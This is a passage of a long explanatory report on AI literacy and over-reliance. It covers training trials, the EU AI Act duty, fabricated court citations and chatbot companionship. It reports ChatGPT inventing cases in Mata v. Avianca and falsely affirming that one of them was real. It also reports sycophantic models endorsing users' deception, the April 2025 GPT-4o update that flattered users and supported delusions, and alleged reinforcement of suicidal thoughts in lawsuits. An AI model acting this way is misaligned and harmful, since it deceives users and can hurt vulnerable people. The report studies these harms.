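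People who over-rely on AI may also lose skills or fail to learn them. In the Melbourne survey, 49 percent of employees said they at least sometimes had AI do a task instead of learning to do it themselves. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI developers and researchers have neglected this risk. They ran a keyword search on the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to users' cognition or mental health, none about the loss of skills. Such a search will miss some relevant work, and psychologists and education researchers mostly publish elsewhere, but ten papers out of 18,000 is still very few.

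### Do people who know more rely on AI less?

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found, in comparisons between countries and six further studies, that people who scored lower on AI literacy were usually more receptive to AI. They were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, such as writing a poem, but they did not think it more capable or more ethical than other people did. The link between lower literacy and receptivity was weaker for tasks that seem less distinctively human.

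If that is right, literacy lessons might reduce over-reliance by removing the awe, but they might also discourage people from using AI where it would help them. The paper also notes that companies could profit by targeting customers who know less about AI. Sellers therefore have a commercial reason not to explain their products too well.

In an American survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict regulation of AI, people with high knowledge scores were more skeptical of advanced AI and more supportive of heavy regulation. But people who called themselves advanced or expert had views closer to those of the low scorers. Verí also cites a test of 800 Israeli adults in which people who knew more about how to judge AI's claims trusted generative AI less.

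The Melbourne survey is only weak evidence against this. AI literacy was the strongest predictor of how often employees used AI, but Gillespie and colleagues asked people to rate their own literacy, whereas Tully's team tested it. People who use AI a lot have good reason to think they are skilled at it, so their ratings are a poor measure of what they know.

The same distinction changes how to interpret a finding by Fernandes and colleagues in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. They asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test using ChatGPT. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population working without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

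The study measured AI literacy with a questionnaire on which people rate their own abilities. Someone who overrates their grasp of machine learning may well overestimate their test score too. The experiment shows that people who feel expert are poor judges of their work with AI. It doesn't show whether people who actually know more are worse judges, and self-rated knowledge correlates too weakly with actual knowledge to assume so. News reports nevertheless took the result to mean that knowledge of AI makes people overconfident.

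### Trials of lessons, warnings and prompts

Few randomized trials have tested AI training, and those that observed behavior are mostly discouraging. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran one with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They designed a business problem on which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, tended to give a plausible but wrong answer. About 84 percent of the consultants who worked without AI got it right, compared with 70 percent of those given GPT-4 and 60 percent of those given GPT-4 and a short training session on how to use it well. The training covered effective prompting, which may have made the consultants more willing to trust GPT-4's answers.

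In an experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025), teaching students about ChatGPT's limits did not significantly reduce how often they adopted its wrong suggestions. Final-year high school students solved math puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. A randomly chosen group first read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. Across both groups, students adopted 52 percent of the wrong suggestions. Those who had read the text ignored more of the correct suggestions than those who hadn't.

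That side effect matters because real chatbots are right far more than half the time. As with tips on spotting false news, a general warning reduces total errors only if wrong answers are common enough. A warning that made sense for an unreliable model can therefore do net harm when used with a more reliable one.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions alone and then again after seeing a chatbot's advice. One group saw a disclaimer telling them not to rely on the advice blindly, another saw the uncertain parts highlighted, and a third saw reasoning that did not state the answer outright. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve people's judgment about when to rely on the advice.

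More specific signals have worked better. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with a simulated AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Vaguer wording had a weaker effect. In a later experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, both correct and incorrect. Links to sources and visible contradictions within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers.

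An interface can also force people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of doing this with 199 people, such as requiring them to make a decision before seeing the suggestion. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least, so a company competing for users has little reason to add them.

The largest measured benefit came from changing the product. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey over several math sessions. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A second version gave hints and withheld answers, which protected students whether or not they understood the risk to their learning. They did 127 percent better in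 practice than the control group and about as well on the exam.

Apart from the Turkish study, these chatbot experiments measured behavior in a single session. Nobody knows whether the gains last a month, and the effects of lessons on spotting false news usually fade within weeks without reminders. There is even less evidence for the kind of courses employers buy, because evaluations of them mostly rely on participants' own estimates of how much they learned.

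Employees' own reports suggest that training has mixed effects. In the Melbourne survey, 63 percent of AI-trained employees had used AI in complacent or inappropriate ways, compared with 46 percent of untrained employees. Trained employees were also more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time (53 percent against 40 percent). Both differences remained after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI. This is a survey, so training may not have caused either difference. Employers may train staff who already used AI most boldly, and trained staff may be better at recognizing when they have broken a rule.

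### Learning by using

Another view is that people learn about AI mainly by using it, as Thierer would expect, and that formal lessons teach the wrong things. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed picture of such learning in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, which analyzes about 122,000 conversations from 80 creative communities on Reddit between April 2022 and February 2025. Members mostly discussed how to get work done, sharing prompts, fixing one another's problems and working out how to fit AI into their routines. They discussed AI's capabilities and ethics mainly after prominent events such as the release of a new model.

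Liu and colleagues conclude that teaching should start from practical skills, whereas most official frameworks start from concepts. Their evidence comes from forum discussions, so it can't establish whether participants' skills improved. People who post in such forums are also unusually motivated.

Whether people learn AI's limits by using it depends mainly on whether they can see its mistakes. An illustrator can see that an image has gone wrong and try again. A person who asks about a drug interaction or a tax rule usually can't see the error, and may never connect a later problem with the answer. This could explain why daily users in the Rutgers survey were so much more confident than other people but scored about the same. They may have learned to get useful output without learning to recognize when it is false. Early drivers got clearer feedback, since a near miss is obvious to everyone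 involved.

Training can supply the missing feedback. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. The experiment was small and predates chatbots, but it suggests that a course should have people experience a convincing wrong answer in their own field, not just tell them about hallucinations.

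### Europe's duty to train staff

The EU has gone further than any other large jurisdiction in making AI literacy a legal duty. Since February 2, 2025, Article 4 of its AI Act has applied to companies that provide AI systems and organizations that use them. They must take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and others who operate AI for them have a sufficient level of AI literacy. The level required depends on people's experience and education, the setting, and whom the AI affects.

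The duty is broad, but the Act attaches no specific fine to it. Member states can set penalties, though national authorities were due to start enforcing the duty only in August 2026. Under European Commission guidance, organizations need neither a certificate nor a test of what employees know, so an employer can comply by running a course that has no effect. The duty also doesn't cover consumers who use AI at home.

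In November 2025 the Commission proposed to weaken Article 4 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. Companies would no longer have a general obligation to promote AI literacy. Instead, member states and the Commission would encourage them to do so. The Commission argued that a uniform duty burdened smaller firms in particular. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the obligation. At that point the original duty still applied, and the European Parliament and the member states were considering the change.

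The proposal left a narrower requirement in place. Organizations that use high-risk AI, for example in hiring or credit decisions, must assign human overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also says these overseers should be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. This requirement fits the evidence somewhat better than Article 4, because it ties training to a particular system and a particular decision. But the doctors in Pakistan were also competent and trained, and being aware of a bias does not remove it.

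### Lessons in schools

School programs will reach far more people. Taiwan requires instruction about AI from middle school. Beijing has required at least eight hours a year in its schools since autumn 2025. In September 2025, Estonia began a program to give about 20,000 upper-secondary students access to AI tools and to train their teachers. In the United States, a presidential order in April 2025 promoted AI education but did not create a national curriculum.

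The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission published a draft framework for school AI literacy in May 2025. It groups what students should learn into engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. The OECD also plans to test media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international assessment of 15-year-olds. Students will use simulated versions of the internet, social media and generative AI, and decide what to believe and use.

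A test of this kind should reveal more than a questionnaire, because it records what students do. But it will come late, since by 2029 ChatGPT will have been available for more than six years and many of the students will have used chatbots since primary school. A single round of PISA can show which countries' students do better but not which lessons caused the difference, so governments that want to know would have to run their own trials.

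### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

Some knowledge about how to use AI has become outdated in less than three years, whereas a driver who learned to brake in 1950 could still brake in 1970. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised one model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 percent. The phrase became a standard part of prompting courses. By 2025, Meincke and colleagues found that such instructions gave little or no benefit with newer models that reason before answering, and made those models take 20 to 80 percent longer. Liu and colleagues note that users may have to keep adapting because techniques that suit one model can fail with the next.

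Lessons on spotting fakes become outdated for the same reason. Gray and colleagues (2025) gave people five minutes of training on flaws in computer-generated faces, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. Ordinary participants who had the training identified 51 percent of the fakes, while those without it identified 31 percent. Even the trained group did no better than chance, and the training will stop working once image generators stop making those mistakes.

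Test questions about AI can also go out of date. Saying that a chatbot looks up its answers was clearly wrong when chatbots relied only on what they had learned in training, but many now search the web before they reply. A student who says this today is partly right about the product but still wrong about how it composes the reply.

Rogers's distinction between how-to knowledge and principles knowledge helps identify what is worth teaching. Prompting tricks and lists of telltale flaws are how-to knowledge, and each new model can make them obsolete. The principle that a fluent, confident answer may be false has held for every chatbot so far. But how often this happens, and on which subjects, keeps changing, and users need current information about both to decide when an answer is worth checking. They can't get that from a course taken once, but they could get it from warnings attached to particular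 answers, if the company that runs the model measures its errors and keeps the warnings current.

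## False citations in court filings

By November 2026, a public database listed more than 2,300 cases in which lawyers or people representing themselves had relied on material that AI invented. This happened in a field where user literacy and professional norms should be especially likely to prevent over-reliance. Lawyers spend years learning to read and cite court decisions, they had a duty to check their sources long before ChatGPT existed, and judges can punish them if they don't. False citations are also easier to catch than most AI errors, because free websites can often show within a minute whether a decision exists, and the opposing side has a strong reason to check.

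### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused this time limit. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what they did next.

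Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years of experience who practiced only in state courts, did the research. His firm's legal database gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from news reports and family members and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit, and it produced a general argument without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up.

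A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on March 1, 2023, after reading it for flow and grammar but without looking up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions and listed seven. Castel also searched, then ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine. On April 25, LoDuca and his colleague submitted eight, including excerpts from six decisions that did not exist.

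One of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had the names of real appeals judges and the docket number of a different case. Its text began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had looked for the full text and failed to find it, but testified that he had thought such cases might be unpublished or hard to get. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases.

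On May 25, after Castel had threatened sanctions, the lawyers first admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT. In June, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they stood by the cases after repeated warnings. Fake citations are also easy to spread by accident. The lawyers' own defense counsel listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of a brief before correcting the mistake.

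The case became famous. The programmer Willison (2025) recalls having expected the publicity to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against doing the same.

### Growth in recorded cases

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting decisions that dealt with AI-invented material. His database, which *AI Hallucination Cases* describes as a work in progress, covers cases where a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. The table combines Charlotin's own count for May 2026 with counts from *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (The Decoder), Social Science Space, the legal data company Vaquill, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

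| Date | Cases recorded worldwide |
|---|---|
| About the end of May 2025 | 129 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 719 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

About two-thirds of the cases recorded by October 2026 were American. Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The labels separating the two groups seem fairly reliable. A Stanford Law School researcher checked 117 American entries for lawyers and other legal staff and found only two that involved people without a lawyer and one duplicate, according to Stanford CIS.

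The number of new cases seems to be falling, but the counts for the latest quarters are probably incomplete because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 719 in mid-December 2025. Decisions from the last two weeks of that month might explain about 75 of the extra 225, so Charlotin must have found roughly 150 later. If late additions raised the third-quarter count by a similar proportion, about a fifth, it would reach around 450 and most of its decline would disappear.

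Some of the fall is probably real, since Charlotin is also adding cases more slowly. The database grew by about five cases a day between mid-May and October 10, then by three or four a day over the next six weeks. There is no such slowdown in Britain, where a barrister's tracker of suspected and confirmed cases rose from 76 in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

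### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of recorded cases depends on how much people use AI and how often they get caught, as well as on how often they file something false:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with false material × share of those that reach the database

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-assisted filings triple, the share with false material halves, and courts become twice as likely to notice and write about it. Recorded cases would then triple (3 × 0.5 × 2), even though each AI-assisted filing is half as likely to contain false material.

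Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares an earlier count of about 955 American cases with false citations to the roughly 40 million cases filed in the country since January 2023, which gives about one in 41,000. Clio sells software to law firms, but it acknowledges that many false citations must have gone unnoticed. A larger problem is that the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI. Nobody knows how many cases involved AI, but if 5 percent did, the detected rate among them would be about one in 2,100.

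The growing number of lawyers using AI cannot by itself explain the surge in 2025. In the American Bar Association's technology surveys, the share of lawyers whose firms used AI tools rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024. Even if every remaining lawyer had started in 2025, the number of users would have slightly more than tripled, while recorded cases involving lawyers rose nearly fifteenfold. Lawyers who already used AI may have used it for many more filings, and judges and opponents learned what to look for. Charlotin also started the database that year, and earlier cases were harder to find. Those changes could account for the rest of the increase even if lawyers became no more careless.

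### Rules, warnings and sanctions

The court punished Mata's lawyers under an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who files a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their claims. In July 2024 the American Bar Association explained in Formal Opinion 512 how existing ethical duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use and check the output, though how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies for their firms. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities decide whether to discipline a lawyer.

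Some judges went further. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked its output. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar rule but decided against it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), one state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. People without lawyers can also learn of these requirements if they read the rules.

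In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five decisions that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cited decisions were invented. The judges warned that lawyers who put false citations before a court could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, prosecution for perverting the course of justice. They also concluded that guidance alone was not enough and asked the profession's leaders to do more.

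Lawyers continued to file false citations. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems in 2026. In one, a barrister in a $21 million oil dispute relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge. A senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer produced during an internet search, according to an excerpt guestposter posted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). If so, the prosecutor may have relied on AI without opening a chatbot.

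The heaviest American penalties have grown since *Mata*. Vaquill lists an Oregon case that cost more than $110,000 and another in which a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months. In New York, a judge ended a case because of one lawyer's false citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). But the median payment was only $3,000 among the 158 American lawyers' cases with a recorded payment, less than in *Mata*. Only about a fifth of all the American lawyers' cases led to a professional sanction.

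Judges often punish a cover-up more harshly than the original error. In two 2026 appeals, the courts said they would probably or possibly have imposed lighter sanctions if the lawyers had been frank. This gives lawyers a reason to correct filings promptly, which matters because false citations waste other people's time. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a judge on the busy Texas border who complained of having "scant resources to spare" for finding them.

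No evidence shows that any of these responses lowered the error rate. *Mata* and the American Bar Association's opinion both came before the steepest rise in recorded cases, though the rise might have been steeper without them. Researchers could compare courts that require a certificate with courts that don't, much as they compared states with and without seat-belt laws. They would need to check a random sample of filings themselves, because judges who require certificates may also look harder for fakes. Those courts would then record more cases even if the requirement reduced false citations.

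### Research tools and citation checkers

Lawyers can also use AI products built for legal research, which search a database of real decisions before answering. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford published the first careful test of these tools. Products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of about 200 legal questions, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 on its own. These figures include answers that cited a real case for something it did not hold, so the tools invented far fewer cases than the figures suggest.

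Those products have since changed, so the 2024 figures are weak evidence of their accuracy now. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave about 200 research questions to three legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without AI. The AI systems scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. The test did not include the largest legal databases, and the models behind all these tools have improved since.

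According to the Russian magazine TechInsider, Stanford researchers found that the newest language models almost never cite works that don't exist. They also found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools largely explain the recent fall in court cases. That opinion deserves some weight, though Charlotin has developed an automatic citation checker and so has an interest in technical solutions.

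Software can easily check whether a cited case exists, but checking whether it supports the argument is much harder. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real decision cited for the wrong point passes the standard database check and may survive a quick skim. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The number of recorded cases could therefore fall partly because the remaining errors are harder to catch.

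Lawyers can also misunderstand what a specialized product does. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight filings cited nonexistent authorities. The lawyer who used the AI believed that the platform was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations, but it did neither (Brinsa, *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*). Vendors share the blame. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin found that most of the main vendors had overstated how well their products avoided hallucinations and later backtracked.

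### Are lawyers learning?

An optimist could say the legal profession is adapting quickly. Judges and opponents now know what to look for, so they catch more fakes, and other lawyers learn from the publicity to check their citations. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. A pessimist could say people keep making a mistake they know about because the output looks finished. A chatbot's brief has case names, dates and confident reasoning, which in the past usually meant that someone had done the research.

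Several recent cases support the pessimistic view, because the lawyers involved must have known the risk. In November 2026, a Delaware court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with quotations that did not exist. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). When told about the error, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer admitted "a serious error" after an opponent exposed six fake cases, but the reply brief containing that admission cited more fake cases. The papers in that appeal had 23 fake citations in all.

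These are the worst examples, and nobody publishes a list of lawyers who caught a fake citation before filing. Most lawyers who use AI probably check their citations, or the courts would have found many more cases. Their training and fear of sanctions very likely make the error rate much lower. But those safeguards already existed in 2023, so the best explanation for the recent decline is that the models improved.

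Better models could also weaken the habit of checking. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in ten of the citations a model produces is fake, and lawyers catch 90 percent of the fakes. One in every 100 citations it produces is then a fake that reaches the court. If a better model produces only one fake in 100, but lawyers relax and catch only half, the rate falls to one in 200. Fewer fakes reach the court, but each fake the model produces is five times as likely to get past the lawyer.

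Professional norms have even less effect on people without a lawyer, who account for about 59 percent of the American cases. They were never trained to look up court decisions, and no bar association can suspend them. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, points out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so it isn't surprising that many turn to free or cheap AI tools. Without a chatbot, they may get no legal advice.

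## Chatbots as companions and advisers

Advice about a marriage, a panic attack or a drug is much harder to check than whether a court decision exists, which anyone can look up. Gottfried and colleagues report that one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice in February 2026. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives the breakdown by age.

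| Age | Emotional support or advice (%) | Companionship (%) | Medical advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| 30–49 | 13 | 6 | 25 |
| 50–64 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| 65 and over | 2 | 1 | 11 |

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2025, 12 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had gotten emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16 percent had used one for casual conversation. Overall, 64 percent of the teenagers used chatbots, but only about half of the parents thought their child did.

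These surveys don't show how often people seek such support or how much they depend on it. People probably seek much of this support from general-purpose products, since 44 percent of adults use ChatGPT and at most one in ten use Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions.

### How a conversation can go wrong

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so training models on users' ratings may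 make the problem worse.

Long conversations are riskier than short ones. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. A model bases each reply partly on the conversation so far, so pages of despair or suspicion can make despairing or suspicious replies more likely. Even a safeguard that never weakens is more likely to fail at least once in a long conversation. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 10 percent after 10 replies and 63 percent after 100.

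People also mistake fluency for understanding. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Knowing that a chatbot is a machine may therefore not be enough to prevent attachment.

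### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) notes that users reported it supported delusions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

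The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. A small user trial can't reveal a fault that users enjoy if it measures only their approval. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavior problems, even when the metrics look good.

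OpenAI corrected this mistake far faster than any car maker could have. Staff saw the problem by Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night and restored the previous version over about 24 hours from Monday. But the previous version was still GPT-4o, and most of the lawsuits against the company concern that model's ordinary behavior, not its behavior during the four days of the update.

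### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The table converts the shares in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) into numbers of users, based on the 800 million weekly users reported for that month in Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

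| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because some people show more than one kind of sign. At this scale, even rare failures affect many people. If ChatGPT gave a harmful reply to one in a hundred of the users who showed suicidal intent, 12,000 people a week would receive one.

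The true numbers could be higher or lower. OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates and warns that detecting rare events produces false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that 0.1 percent of users express suicidal intent, and that a detector finds 80 percent of them but also flags 0.07 percent of everyone else. It would flag 0.15 percent of users, nearly half of them wrongly, and miss a fifth of those who express suicidal intent.

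A count of people in crisis also can't show that the chatbot caused the crisis. In a federal survey, 1.4 percent of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in 2023. If these people spent six weeks on average planning suicide and all of them mentioned it to ChatGPT every week, about 0.16 percent of users would mention a plan in any given week. Six weeks is a guess, and ChatGPT's users are not a representative sample of American adults, but by this calculation OpenAI's figure is about what one might expect even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

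OpenAI could investigate causes better than outsiders can. It releases many changes gradually, so it could compare users who got a new model early with similar users who got it late, much as economists compared colleges before and after Facebook arrived.

### Trials of ordinary chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is the best-known trial of ordinary chatbot use. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

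People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more at the end of the study, after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it longer. On average, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly during the month, but everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

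The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. For the same amount of use, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 lower on emotional dependence than people with text, on a scale from 1 to 5. This comparison is imperfect because people with the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day and people with text for 4.4, so adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect. People assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than people who could choose their topics.

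Few participants resembled the people in the lawsuits. Their average age was 40, most had never used a companion chatbot, and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day or, for comparison, to play word games. After three weeks, they found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. In a study of 3,532 people, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot's replies encouraged a personal relationship. A month of conversations brought no clear improvement in psychological or social health, although stronger encouragement increased signs of attachment. Short, moderate use therefore seems to do the average adult little harm or good, but trials of this size could easily miss severe harm to one person in 10,000.

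### Chatbots built for therapy

Chatbots designed for treatment have better results. A 2023 review by Li and colleagues combined 15 randomized trials and found that such programs moderately reduced depression and distress but did not clearly improve general well-being. Most of these programs used scripts or older technology, which can't generate new answers.

In 2025 Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. They studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot, which the team had trained on conversations written with clinicians, and the rest were put on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the chatbot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The benefit was large, but part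 of it may have come from getting any attention at all, since people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. Staff also monitored the conversations for signs of danger, a safeguard that few commercial chatbots offer.

Approval rules discourage companies from selling therapy chatbots. Woebot, a therapy chatbot with supporting trials, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorization. A general chatbot that makes no medical claims can have the same conversations without authorization. E-cigarette sellers also avoided drug regulation by making no medical claims.

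### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn him into an abusive emotional relationship. A federal judge in Florida let the case proceed against the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired them. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle this case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms they did not immediately disclose, according to ABC 17 News. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it. The settlements did not determine whether the chatbots had caused any of the harm.

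The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT became their son's "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

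Seven more suits followed in November 2025, and in February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases together in San Francisco (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users dangerous information. Their motion describes eight cases, including five about the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). Three of the five were adults, whom limits on minors would not have covered.

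The families were still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). They include the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. In October, it filed this case and two others, in which adults say ChatGPT made them psychotic.

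Other suits concern harm to third parties or bad medical advice:

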